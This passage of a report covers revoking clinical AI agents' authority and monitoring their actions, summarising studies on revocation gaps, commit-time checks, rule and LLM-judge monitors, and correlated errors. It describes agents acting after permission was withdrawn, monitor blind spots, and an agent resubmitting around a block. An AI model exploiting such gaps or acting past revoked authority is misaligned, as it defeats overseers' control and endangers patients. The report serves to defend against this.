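2. Invalidate the credentials of every sub-agent, including any that the sub-agents created in turn.
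3. Drain or cancel queued work. Draining means letting the waiting items finish, which may be fine for appointment reminders. Prescriptions should wait until a clinician has looked at them.
4. Find in-flight actions, such as an order that a laboratory has received but not yet carried out.
5. Correct what has taken effect. In the record, this usually means marking an entry as an error and leaving it visible, because someone may already have acted on it.
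6. Confirm that nothing is still running.

If a hospital empties the queue before it has dealt with the sub-agents, they may refill it within a minute.

A stop control in the agent's own software may do very little to withdraw the agent's authority. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used frameworks, the ready-made software on which developers build agents. Five can pause an agent until a person approves an action, but in all five the pause held up only that action, while another from the same step went ahead. For example, a clinical agent might message a patient about a higher dose while waiting for a doctor to approve it. The doctor might then reject the dose after the patient has read the message. Khan also found that some actions took effect after the software had reported a cancellation or a timeout.

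How often this happens depends on whether the model tries to do several things at once. With real models running the agents, 215 of 1,200 runs leaked an action in this way. On a more natural set of customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so the flaw did not appear. Khan's remedy is a separate gate that every action must pass through. It blocked every kind of violation in the tests, provided no action can reach the outside world by another route. Enforcement belongs outside the model because a model may not stop itself if it is mistaken, manipulated or unaware of the revocation.

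### A confirmed revocation may still be incomplete

Large systems often put a gateway, a software checkpoint, in front of each tool an agent uses. A gateway may keep its own copy of the agent's permission so that it doesn't have to query the central permission service for every request, in which case a revocation has to reach every copy.

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide revocation into six stages. The permission service records the revocation (C0), puts a notice in a queue (C1) and gets confirmation that the notice arrived (C2). A receiver checks and stores the notice (C3). Every gateway applies the revocation (C4), and no forbidden action takes effect during a set period afterward (C5). They count a revocation as complete only when C0, C4 and C5 all hold.

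Their main experiment shows what can go wrong between C3 and C4. Two receivers each sent instructions to four gateways. The researchers cut the link between the second receiver and its gateways, then revoked a permission. Both receivers confirmed and stored the notice, so everything looked normal from the center. The researchers then sent 225 requests that the gateways should have refused. The 112 that went through the cut-off gateways all took effect, changing real files and database entries. The same thing happened in all 30 rounds and in another 30 on a second set of machines. Once the link was restored, the gateways refused every request.

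The figure of 112 out of 225 doesn't show how often revocations fail, because the researchers disabled half the gateways and about half the requests got through. But the logs up to C3 were identical whether or not the revocation worked, so no check that relies on those logs can detect a failed revocation. In a further test, where an agent chose its own next step, the agent made 31 more requests when the revocation reached every gateway, and the gateways refused them all. When the revocation reached only some gateways, 344 requests were allowed, and these made 145 changes.

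To confirm that a revocation worked, a hospital has to check the systems that receive the agent's requests. It could send a harmless test request through each gateway using the revoked credential, then look in the record for new entries from the agent.

### Root-scoped quiescence

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, September 2026) sets out formally what evidence would justify telling a ward that an agent has stopped. It first shows why the usual signs are not enough. A cancellation message can come back as successful, the token can stop working and the program can close, but if a queue had already accepted a message from the agent, a remote program can still turn that message into a final action.

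A root is the original grant of permission from which all others derive, such as a hospital's decision to let an agent renew blood-pressure drugs. Each root has a version number, and revoking the root retires its current version. A sink is a place where an action becomes final, such as the part of the record that holds active orders. A fence is a rule at a sink that rejects any action that relies on a retired version.

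A root has reached "root-scoped quiescence" when every sink on a fixed list has put up its fence, has a receipt for every relevant action it accepted under the old version before the fence went up, and accepts no action under the old version afterward. Every task, credential and message that depended on the old version must also be closed, accounted for or moved to another valid permission.

Each sink compares actions with the fence in its own log, so the clocks of the hospital and the laboratory don't need to agree. Messages between systems need a separate check:

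messages sent = messages listed at the moment of revocation = messages with a final answer

The protocol matches messages individually instead of comparing totals, because one lost message and one duplicate would leave the total unchanged. Without this check, two systems could each correctly report that they had no work left while a message was still traveling between them.

The algorithm first retires the old version of the agent's authority in a permanent ledger, which prevents anyone from issuing new permissions under it. At the same moment, it freezes the lists of systems to check and messages already sent. It then finds all the work that relies on the retired version and blocks it at every sink, the point where an action would take effect. Each system closes or accounts for its share of the work and returns a signed report, and a verifier combines the reports. A shared sub-agent like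 the one in *VERA* may continue under its other permission, but only after it is explicitly switched to that permission and only if its remaining task stays the same.

The verifier can reach three verdicts. "Quiescent" means all the evidence is in and nothing can still act under the old version. "Not quiescent" means the verifier has found something still open. "Indeterminate" means evidence is missing or contradictory, and waiting longer does not turn this verdict into a success.

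Zhu and Wang tested a working version on 17 scripted cases, and all 17 came out as expected. The most informative cases involved an action that the agent had scheduled before anyone tried to stop it:

| What the test did | Cases | The late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | Took effect in both |
| Retired the root, with no fence | 1 | Took effect |
| Retired the root and put up a fence | 2 | Rejected in both |
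| Did the same, then restarted the system | 1 | Rejected |
| Did the same, with a program still holding old data | 1 | Rejected |

A second program, written separately as a check, gave the same results in all 17 cases. It also rejected all 44 records that the researchers had altered to hide a violation.

These numbers are small, and the researchers wrote both the cases and the expected answers. All the tests ran on a local system without any outside company's software. They are good evidence that the fence is responsible for the result, since adding it changed the outcome. They don't show that a hospital could get its record vendor, laboratory and pharmacy network to supply fences and signed reports. Zhu and Wang also prove mathematically that the protocol never declares quiescence falsely, but the proof assumes that the list of systems is complete, so it doesn't apply if a hospital forgets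 an old connection. If a system offers neither a fence nor a full account of its work, the verdict stays "indeterminate", and many outside pharmacies might well offer neither.

### Checking again when the action takes effect

A fence is one way to check an agent's permission late, when the agent submits an action, but many systems check it before the agent starts work. Suppose a hospital's software confirms at 9:50 that an agent may renew a patient's lisinopril, and the agent reads the record, prepares the prescription and submits it at 10:05. If the software doesn't check again, revoking the agent's permission at 10:00 won't stop the prescription.

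In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proposes a second check at the moment of commit, the last point at which a system can still withhold the action. The check would confirm that the permission is still in force, that the facts behind it are still current, and that any required earlier steps are finished. The action must also be exactly the one permitted, so approval for 10 mg does not cover 20 mg. The route by which the request arrives, such as a particular sub-agent, must still be open.

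All these conditions must hold for the same approval. Suppose a doctor approves a prescription renewal based on a potassium test from March. A new result arrives in April, and a colleague approves the renewal after seeing it but then withdraws that approval. A program that checks each condition separately could find that the first approval is still active and that the second is based on the latest result, and send the prescription even though no doctor currently approves the renewal in light of the April test.

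Santos-Grueiro tested the idea on agents that fix software and then publish the result. In 12 runs, the agent lost its permission to publish before it had finished. All 12 changes still went through when the publishing service checked only that the target hadn't changed, but none did when it also checked permission at commit. The full check added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds, so speed is no reason to leave it out.

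The study also tested whether telling an agent that its permission has been withdrawn is enough to stop it. Five models did a series of tasks under an explicit rule about permission. When they received timely notice of the withdrawal, three avoided nearly all unauthorized actions, and the other two did less well. Without notice, all five mostly went ahead, even when they could have looked up the change. A notice is still worth sending, because an agent that has been told of the withdrawal can hand over its work in better order.

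None of these tests involved patients, but the weakness they exploit does not depend on software publishing. A hospital is more likely to have trouble with coverage, because the check protects only the systems that perform it, and a prescription leaves the hospital's systems within seconds.

### An agent revoked at 10:00

Suppose a lisinopril prescription from an agent reaches a pharmacy at 9:52. At 9:58 the agent and its two sub-agents renew their 15-minute tokens, which then expire at 10:13. The hospital revokes the agent at 10:00, when one sub-agent has a second prescription queued for 10:05 and the other is ordering blood tests. Assume no sub-agent's token can outlast the agent's permission, except in the first row, where the hospital only cancels the task and the permission stays in force.

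| Design | The agent and its sub-agents | Prescription queued for 10:05 | Prescription at the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the agent's task | Agent stops; sub-agents may continue and renew their tokens | Goes out | Stays |
| Let the tokens expire | All three can act until 10:13 | Goes out | Stays |
| Revoke the agent's token only | Agent stops at 10:00; sub-agents can act until 10:13 | Goes out | Stays |
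| Revoke all three tokens | All stop once every gateway has applied the revocation | Goes out, unless the queue checks the token again | Stays |
| Check permission at commit | Protected systems refuse their actions from 10:00 | Refused | Stays |
| Root-scoped quiescence | Each system refuses their actions once its fence is up | Refused, if the fence is up by 10:05 | Stays, but appears on the list of accepted actions |

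The designs differ greatly in the middle columns but barely in the last. No form of revocation recalls a prescription that the pharmacy already has, although the quiescence protocol at least notifies the hospital that the prescription exists.

A clinician therefore has to discontinue the prescription in the record, because the agent no longer has permission to send anything. In the United States, the record system can then send the pharmacy a standard electronic message called CancelRx through the same kind of network that carried the prescription. The pharmacy's computer tries to match the message to the original prescription, sometimes with help from staff, and the pharmacy replies that it has accepted or denied the cancellation. If the tablets are still waiting to be collected, the pharmacist puts them back on the shelf. If the patient collected them at 9:57, the cancellation can at most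 prevent further refills, and somebody has to phone the patient.

Some pharmacies' software doesn't handle these messages well, so the hospital also has to phone them. As with Liu and colleagues' receivers, confirmation that a message arrived doesn't prove that anyone acted on it. The hospital should treat a prescription as active until the pharmacy has answered.

The clinician also has to decide whether to cancel the agent's prescriptions at all. The agent's errors may affect only a few of its patients. Cancelling every prescription it sent that morning would be quick, but it would leave the others without the tablets they need for high blood pressure.

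*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "Autonomy Under Law Architecture", in which every agent is on a register that links it to a legally responsible person or organization. Each participating organization, such as a pharmacy, runs a checkpoint that verifies an agent's credential before dealing with the agent. Revoking an agent's credential also invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of its sub-agents, and notice of the revocation goes to the other organizations' checkpoints. A pharmacy that misses the notice may keep accepting the credential until it expires, so the expiry time limits how long a revoked agent can keep operating. The system records both when the authority legally ended and when the agent stopped, so that lawyers can measure the gap.

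In the example, such a checkpoint could catch the 10:05 prescription even if the hospital's own systems let it through, but not the one that arrived at 9:52. The proposal is also untested, and it lists empirical validation among its open questions.

### Do kill switches and rollbacks suit AI agents?

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, doubt that traditional emergency tools will work on agents. A kill switch shuts a system down when specified events occur, so someone must foresee those events. An agent that works in new situations will often go wrong in ways that nobody specified. A rollback returns a system to an earlier safe state, which may be impossible if the agent has done something irreversible. They add that close oversight is expensive and removes some of the benefit of having an agent.

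The point about triggers applies mainly to automatic switches. A pharmacist who finds something odd can ask for a revocation even if nobody predicted the problem. But this depends on the pharmacist noticing, and the agent may renew hundreds of prescriptions first. Clinical agents also tend to have narrower jobs than the general-purpose agents that Gardhouse and colleagues have in mind. A hospital can't list everything that might go wrong with prescription renewals, but it can list the drugs, doses and blood results that should rule a patient out.

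The hospital can also respond to a vague suspicion by revoking only part of the agent's authority, for instance by letting it only draft renewals while someone investigates. Blycha and colleagues suggest narrowing an agent's scope, on terms agreed beforehand, where stopping it completely would cause serious loss.

The objection to rollbacks is harder to answer. Software engineers can restore yesterday's copy of a database, but a patient who has taken a drug for a week is in a new condition, and the safe next step may be a blood test or a gradual change of dose. Zhu and Wang accept this. They don't promise that their protocol can undo anything, and they treat correction as a separate task that needs its own permission. This division is probably right for a hospital, since a clinician should choose the correction for each patient. But it means that revoking an agent's authority can only limit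 how many patients need a correction.

### Off switches in hospitals

*The AI 'kill switch' is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Hasan Ahmad of Parkview Health and other health technology leaders now want an AI tool's kill switch designed before launch. This timing is sensible because the hospital can still list every system the tool will connect to and turn down a vendor whose product has no way to cut off sub-agents.

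What a tool does determines how elaborate its off switch must be. Parkview, in Indiana, sorts AI tools into high, medium and low risk and tests most rigorously those that influence diagnosis or treatment, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How do hospitals define 'safe to deploy' for AI?* Another leader in the same article, Dr. Chawla, said that their organization's AI had "always had a human between the AI and the patient." Turning the AI off there is fairly easy, since a person already handles every case. It becomes harder once an agent has been doing the work alone for a year and the people who used to do it have moved to other jobs.

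The Brooklyn Hospital Center in New York requires everyone to be able to do a task without AI before using an AI tool for it, according to DistilINFO's *Hospitals Fight AI Over-Reliance With Foundational Skills Rule*. Staff may still get out of practice once they start using the tool.

Staff also need time to take over the agent's work. If an agent handles 300 renewals a day and a person needs five minutes for each, switching it off creates 25 hours of work a day, which is more than three people can do in eight-hour shifts. The hospital needs to know in advance who will do this work, or which renewals can safely wait until the next day.

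To keep working after an agent is cut off, hospitals can borrow from the procedures they already use when the electronic record goes down. Staff write orders on paper forms, work from printed medication lists or a read-only copy of the record, and type everything in afterward. Losing one agent is usually less disruptive than losing the whole record, because staff can still use the ordinary screens. But they may need the paper forms if the only quick way to cut off the agent is to shut down a connection that other services share.

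Staff taking over also need a list of which tasks the agent had finished, half finished or not started. If the list exists only in the agent's software, staff may lose access to it when the agent is switched off. It should be stored elsewhere, in a form that a nurse can print.

A hospital can test revocation with a drill on an invented patient, preferably at night, when the person who set up the system is off duty. The team revokes the agent's authority while one of its orders is queued and another has already been sent, then measures how long each system takes to refuse its requests. Someone then finds the sent order and cancels it as they would in a real emergency.

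The drill should include turning the agent back on, because restoring its authority can also be dangerous. If a nurse renewed a prescription by hand during the outage and the agent's old request is still in the queue, the patient may get the drug twice. Zhu and Wang's protocol avoids one version of this problem by giving the agent a new permission and never reactivating a retired one. The fences continue to reject any message that relies on the old permission. Someone still has to review the agent's unfinished requests and mark those that staff have already handled.

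## When should a monitor stop the AI without waiting for a person?

A monitor can check each of an AI system's proposed actions in a fraction of a second, day or night. It will also stop some appropriate actions, and each false stop delays someone's treatment or takes up a clinician's time. Whether it should stop an action without waiting for a person depends on how likely and how severe the harm from that action is, and on the consequences of stopping it.

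### The stopping rule

Let p be the probability that an action harms the patient if it goes ahead, H the cost of that harm and C the cost of a stop. Letting the action go ahead costs p × H on average. Stopping it costs C, whether or not the action was harmful. Stopping is therefore the cheaper choice when p × H is greater than C, which gives the rule

stop when p > C ÷ H

Suppose holding a lisinopril renewal until a clinician has looked at it costs $20 in staff time and delay, and a harmful renewal costs $10,000. The monitor should then hold any renewal with more than a 0.2% chance of harm. If the agent is sending appointment reminders, and holding one also costs $20 but a bad one costs only $40, the monitor should step in only when the chance of a mistake is above 50%. These figures are invented, but any real threshold implies a ratio between the cost of a hold and the cost of an error,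 even if nobody wrote it down.

The rule assumes that a stop always prevents the harm. If a stop works only half the time, the threshold doubles. Suspending an insulin pump after a large mistaken dose prevents little of the harm, so the monitor needs to act before the dose.

The harm a stop causes, C, depends on what the pump does afterward. If the pump shuts off, C may be nearly as large as H, and the monitor would need near-conclusive evidence before acting. If the pump instead falls back to a fixed background rate, C is much smaller and the same monitor can act on weaker evidence.

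A person may have information that the monitor lacks, so it is worth asking one when there is time. If the action has not yet taken effect, the monitor can hold it and then ask, though this causes a delay. When a surgical instrument is a quarter of a second from an artery, the monitor has to act on its own estimate.

### Why most stops can be false

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. The monitor has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning that it stops 95% of harmful actions, and a specificity of 98%, meaning that it lets through 98% of harmless ones. On average:

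| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 9.5 | 19.8 | 29.3 |
| Allowed | 0.5 | 970.2 | 970.7 |

Only about a third of the monitor's stops are correct. It wrongly stops only a small share of harmless actions, but there are 99 harmless actions for every harmful one. If only one action in 1,000 were harmful, fewer than 5% of the stops would be correct.

The monitor may still be well worth having. An action that it stops has a 32% chance of being harmful, so the stop is worthwhile if the harm would be more than about three times as bad as a stop. An action that it allows has a 0.05% chance of being harmful, so stopping it would make sense only if the harm would be more than 1,900 times as bad as a stop. In the lisinopril example the ratio is 500, so the hospital should follow the monitor both when it stops an action and when it allows one.

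The calculation counts every false stop as equally harmful, but clinicians who receive many false alerts start to dismiss the true ones as well.

### Fixed rules

The simplest monitor compares each action with written rules, such as a maximum dose or a list of drugs that interact dangerously. For lisinopril, a rule could hold any renewal if the patient's last potassium result was too high or there is no recent result. A rule gives the same answer every time, and a pharmacist can read it and object to it, but it covers only the cases its writers thought of.

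Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, tested rules on six AI agents that did radiology paperwork for invented patients. Many of the files contained a misleading statement, such as a transfer letter that named the wrong side of the body. In one case, a scan had shown a blood clot in the lung, but there was no record that anyone had told the treating doctors. An agent added a finding from the previous day's X-ray to the scan's summary and marked that finding as communicated, which could have suggested that the doctors already knew about the scan's results. A rule blocked the entry because it cited a report from another examination. The agent then removed the line and asked for someone to be told about the clot.

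With only basic permission checks, 19.4% of runs contained at least one serious error. With 11 rules added, the figure was 16.7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The rules mostly checked whether a source existed, was current and belonged to the right patient, so they could not detect errors in a genuine, current letter.

### ClinGuard

Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026), in *ClinGuard*, describe a more elaborate system built mainly on rules. It sits between an AI agent and the hospital's software and handles coordination work, such as arranging a patient's move to a nursing facility. The agent cannot carry out anything itself. It submits a structured proposal, which has to pass five gates in order:

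1. The agent has permission for this patient and this action.
2. Every claim in the proposal points to a source.
3. The proposal follows the hospital's and insurer's policies, including any required earlier steps.
4. It is complete and consistent enough to carry out.
5. It has a risk level, a responsible person and any sign-off that it needs.

ClinGuard's main verdicts are approve, revise and veto. "Revise" returns the proposal to the agent with a list of problems to fix. "Veto" blocks a prohibited step and passes the case to a named person. ClinGuard can also escalate a case when the evidence is unclear. Because "revise" is an option, many stops require only some computer time for the agent's second attempt, and no attention from a clinician.

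Some policies depend on facts that appear only in free-text notes. For these, a separate program extracts the fact and gives a confidence score. If the score falls below a cutoff, initially 0.9, ClinGuard requests a revision or escalates the case. The researchers intend hospitals to adjust the cutoff for each task and to set it higher for irreversible actions. One cutoff can't suit every action. If the score were the probability that an action is safe, the stopping rule would put the cutoff at 0.9 when harm is ten times as bad as a stop, and at 0.998 in the lisinopril example.

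ClinGuard also "fails closed", meaning it authorizes nothing if it cannot check a policy's version or write to its own log. That suits a referral, which can wait an hour, but it would be a bad rule for a drug infusion, where doing nothing may be the more harmful choice.

The researchers tested ClinGuard on stored and synthetic records, with no live patients. With up to 32 simulated users, the checks took less than 1% of the time per proposal, and the language model took nearly all the rest. The researchers altered proposals in five ways, for example by citing a policy that doesn't exist or reporting a half-finished task as complete. ClinGuard caught 91.1% of 1,000 altered proposals for synthetic patients and 87.4% of 500 based on hospital records. For four of the five fault types, it caught at least 99%. For the fifth, a missing prerequisite, it caught 56.5% in the synthetic set and 37.0%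 in the hospital set. The unaltered proposals already lacked a required document, so the check often flagged both versions, which did not count as a catch.

These rates show that the gates work as built, but not how many ordinary errors ClinGuard would catch, because the researchers derived the five faults from the gates' own rules. More worryingly, ClinGuard approved none of the 674 proposals in the speed test. This was partly because documents were missing from the test records, but only about a fifth of the escalated cases contained a violation serious enough for a hard block. A monitor that approves nothing lets no errors through, but a hospital could achieve the same by switching the agent off. Until ClinGuard approves some proposals, nobody can tell how well it separates good ones from bad. Wu and colleagues plan a trial at Duke University's hospitals, in which ClinGuard will at first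 run without carrying out any actions.

### The Simplex architecture

When a machine must keep running and can't wait for a revised proposal, engineers often use the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, trusted controller takes over from a complex one. *S3A* (2012) describes the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity" and lists pacemakers and aircraft electronics among the architecture's uses.

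*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the parts of a run time assurance system. A complex controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the machine, though nobody has fully verified it. A simple safety controller performs less well, but engineers have verified that it is safe. A monitor checks for danger, and decision logic selects which controller's commands reach the machine. In one aircraft system that prevents crashes into the ground, the safety controller performs a fixed roll-and-pull maneuver.

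Deciding when to switch is the difficult part. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes one test, which checks whether the machine would stay within safe limits if the complex controller acted for one more interval and the safety controller then took over permanently. If so, the complex controller may go ahead. The switch therefore happens at the last moment when the safety controller can still prevent harm.

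An insulin pump might apply the test to a patient whose glucose is 130 mg/dL and will fall by 35 from insulin already in the body. A learned dosing program proposes a dose that would lower it by another 40. Even if the safety controller gave no more insulin afterward, glucose would fall to 55, below a limit of 70, so the pump refuses the dose. A dose that lowered glucose by 20 would leave it at 75 and pass. The test accounts for insulin's lasting effect before delivery, while the pump can still veto the dose.

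The prediction is only as accurate as the model of the patient. If an evening run that the model does not account for lowers glucose by a further 10, the dose the monitor allowed leaves the patient at 65. A real pump would need a margin for this, and with a larger margin the monitor would refuse more doses.

The safety guarantee also requires the safety controller and the decision module to run correctly, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out. *S3A* puts both on a separate chip so that malware in the complex controller can't disable them. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, show that checks during operation can replace advance proof that the backup is safe, so engineers can use a backup that works well but is hard to verify. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*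 (2026) still builds its protection for running systems on Simplex.

Prescribing agents fit the design less well, because no simple formula defines a safe prescription. The closest equivalent to a safety controller is to do nothing and call a person. But doing nothing interrupts treatment if the patient has run out of tablets.

### A second model as reviewer

Some designs use a second language model to review the first one's actions, because it can read a letter or a note that no rule covers. When Eminovic and colleagues added such a checker to their rules, serious errors fell from 16.7% of runs to 13.2%. Together, the rules and the checker removed about a third of the serious errors.

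Only 36% of the blocks were justified with rules alone, and 32% with the checker added. These rates are close to the figure in the invented example, although serious errors were far more common here. The unnecessary blocks did not measurably reduce the share of tasks completed correctly, because an agent could revise a blocked action twice. But revision also gave the agent another chance to get an error through. A serious error remained in 41 of the 170 runs with at least one justified block, for instance because the agent deleted only the claim that had triggered the rule and resubmitted the rest. A monitor that blocks the same agent twice on one case should probably pass the case to a person.

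Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested reviewers more directly. Ghafouri took correct records of agents' work in a simulated health record and made 416 faulty copies, each with one planted error, such as a tenfold dose or a skipped blood test. Six openly available models then judged the correct and faulty versions separately.

The reviewing models' accuracy depended most on what they could see. When they saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and could not pick out the faulty ones. When they also saw the agent's actions and the record's responses, they flagged about 7% of the correct runs and most of the faulty ones. Adding the agent's reasoning did not improve accuracy overall and made misreported test values harder to detect. A monitor should therefore get its own copy of the evidence and not rely on the agent's explanation.

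In a sample of 40 "safe" verdicts, nine were given even though the accompanying explanation stated that the agent's figure contradicted the record. MedGemma, a model with extra medical training, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five models caught all nine. If 1% of actions were faulty, only 25% of the best model's warnings would be right, rising to 63% if 5% were faulty.

Rules and models caught different errors:

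| Planted error | Caught by rules | Caught by a majority of the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped blood test | 100% | 95% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a drug, test or referral | 0% | 100% |
| Misreported value | 70% | 35% |
| All 416 errors | 71% | 87% |

Using both caught 97%. We can't tell from the study how many false stops the rules would add, because Ghafouri selected the correct runs only from those the rules had already passed.

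### When two checks fail together

Suppose two checks each miss 5% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, both miss the same action 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. Now suppose that a tenth of each check's misses have a shared cause, such as a potassium result that never reached the hospital. The shared cause defeats both checks for 0.5% of harmful actions. The remaining misses, 4.5% for each check, are independent and coincide about 0.2% of the time. In total:

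0.5% + (4.5% × 4.5%) ≈ 0.7%

Of 10,000 harmful actions, about 70 get past both checks, instead of the 25 expected if the checks failed independently. A third check with the same weakness barely helps, because it also misses the 0.5% of harmful actions that get past the first two through that weakness.

Ghafouri's rules and models failed almost independently. The rules missed 29% of errors and a majority vote of the models missed 13%. If the two checks were fully independent, about 3.8% of errors would get past both, and the actual figure was 3%. Adding more models helped much less than combining models with rules. The best single model flagged faulty runs 81 percentage points more often than correct ones, and combining all six models raised this only to about 85 points because their errors largely overlapped.

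Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this overlap for nine models from seven families on general language tasks. With k models whose errors have an average correlation of r, the number of independent votes is roughly

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

On the main task, the correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. If two clinical checks each missed 5% of harmful actions and their errors had the same correlation, both would miss about 2.1% of harmful actions, about eight times the 0.25% expected if their errors were independent. The correlation may be different for medical tasks, but it would be a mistake to assume it is zero.

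Buying the second model from another company is only a partial remedy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models' errors overlap more when they come from the same developer, but also when both models are accurate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that a different type of AI judge made nearly all the same confident errors as ordinary language models. As models improve, the second may therefore become a less useful check on the first.

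To measure how often a model and its human reviewers are wrong on the same cases, *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes that hospitals record clinicians' decisions before they see the model's answer. It suggests that a hospital might refuse a model if both are wrong more than 1.2 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent, with a stricter limit for cases that could cause serious harm. The two checks in the example would fail because they are both wrong in 0.7% of cases, which is 2.8 times the 0.25% expected from independent errors.

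### Teams of agents that review each other

Even a capable reviewer may not act on what it finds. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of agents on several tasks. In one, either a single agent or a team of nine built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. They could not meet both goals, so they had to choose how many cases to miss.

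With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was 35 or 36 points for two other models and small for the remaining two. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system.

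Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on patient data, to discover that it missed sepsis cases, or to fix a problem once they found it. Across the models, software built by a single agent caught about 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than software built by a team. After the researchers adjusted for testing, discovery and fixing, the difference was about 4 points.

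In the most reliable remedy, the coordinating agent wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system, and one agent became safety lead, with the power to change any part of the work. Together, these changes raised the share of sepsis cases caught by about 32 percentage points compared with the ordinary team.

The agents were writing software, not approving treatment, and all the models came from one company. In a second task, recommending news articles, diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap. Still, a hospital with several agents should be wary of treating their review of each other's work as a monitor. One monitor should be responsible for the result and able to block it.

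### Confidence thresholds and calibration

The simplest monitor uses the AI system's own estimate of certainty. If its confidence falls below a threshold, the system must pass the case to a person instead of acting alone. Under the stopping rule, the threshold should be 1 − C ÷ H, but this works only if the system is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that it is right in about 90% of the cases to which it gives 90% confidence.

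*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) put 500 medical exam questions to five language models and asked each for its confidence. A second test replaced the correct answer with "insufficient information". The fourth column below, calculated from the published rates, shows the share of each model's errors in the first test that would have passed an 80% confidence threshold.

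| Model | Right answers | Average confidence | Errors that pass the threshold | Chose "insufficient information" in the second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 81% | 20% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 91% | 83% | 38% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71% | 90% | 84% | 37% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 75% | 91% | 89% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B | 50% | 99% | 99% | 24% |

For four of the five models, the threshold would have let through more than 80% of the errors. GPT-5 was close to calibrated, and the threshold would have caught most of its mistakes. But when the right answer was missing, GPT-5 usually picked a wrong one, with an average confidence of 69%. Warning the models that clinical details might be incomplete had little effect on their confidence.

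These are older models, and exam questions are tidier than patients' records. The newest systems may be better calibrated, but greater size alone does not seem to be enough. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that every openly available model it tested on questions about medical images was overconfident, including the larger ones.

The second test resembles the lisinopril case, in which the software may never receive the potassium result. A model can be well calibrated on average and still be highly confident when a crucial fact is missing. A fixed rule that requires a recent potassium result would stop the renewal regardless of the model's confidence, so a confidence threshold should supplement such rules rather than replace them.

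A model's confidence can be low for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the case itself, as when two blood-pressure drugs would suit a patient equally well and the research doesn't favor either. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, for example because its training data included few patients with the same rare kidney disease. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. The type of uncertainty affects what a person should see after an escalation. The model's comparison of the two blood-pressure drugs may be useful to them, but any recommendation for the patient with the rare kidney disease is close to a guess and may mislead them.

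### What prescribers want

In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked US clinicians about these choices in an anonymous online survey. All 136 respondents were authorized to prescribe. Three-quarters were physicians, 22% were nurse practitioners and 3% were physician assistants. Most knew AI well, and 86% used it at work.

The survey first asked whether AI agents should prescribe without a clinician's sign-off. Support was low everywhere and depended on the drug's risk:

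| Type of prescription | Support for patients without complex conditions | Support for medically complex patients |
|---|---|---|
| Refill, low-risk drug | 23.5% | 14% |
| Refill, high-risk drug | 5% or less | 5% or less |
| New prescription, low-risk drug | 5% or less | 5% or less |
| New prescription, high-risk drug | 5% or less | 5% or less |

More than 83% opposed each type in the last three rows. Utah's renewal pilot resembles the only use with noticeable support, but fewer than one in four supported even that use.

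The researchers then described a "calibrated confidence-based escalation mechanism", which halts the agent and sends the case to a clinician when confidence falls below a threshold. Respondents were asked how much this affected their willingness to let AI agents prescribe, and 67.4% chose the strongest answer, that they would not permit it without the mechanism. They also compared two agents with one that never escalates, on a scale from 1 (much worse for patient safety) to 5 (much better). The agent with calibrated escalation averaged 3.71 and the one with uncalibrated escalation averaged 2.06, so on average respondents considered uncalibrated escalation worse than none. They may be right if people become less careful because they think the system will ask for help.

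No option for who should set the threshold won a majority of the prescribers, but 59.5% chose regulators, independent clinical boards or bodies with several kinds of member. Only 5.3% chose the AI company. Under the stopping rule, setting a threshold means judging how much delay is acceptable to prevent a given harm, so the prescribers had good reason not to leave it to the company.

The survey described the two kinds of uncertainty without using their technical names. In one scenario, several drugs were reasonable choices, and in the other, the AI's training data contained few patients like this one. About 60% of respondents said the scenarios called for fundamentally different approaches, and another 10% saw minor differences. When several drugs were reasonable, 71.0% wanted a summary of the options with the AI's relative confidence in each, and 15.3% wanted only the patient's clinical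 data, without the AI's suggestions. When the patient was unusual, 36.9% wanted the summary and 46.9%, still less than a majority, wanted only the data.

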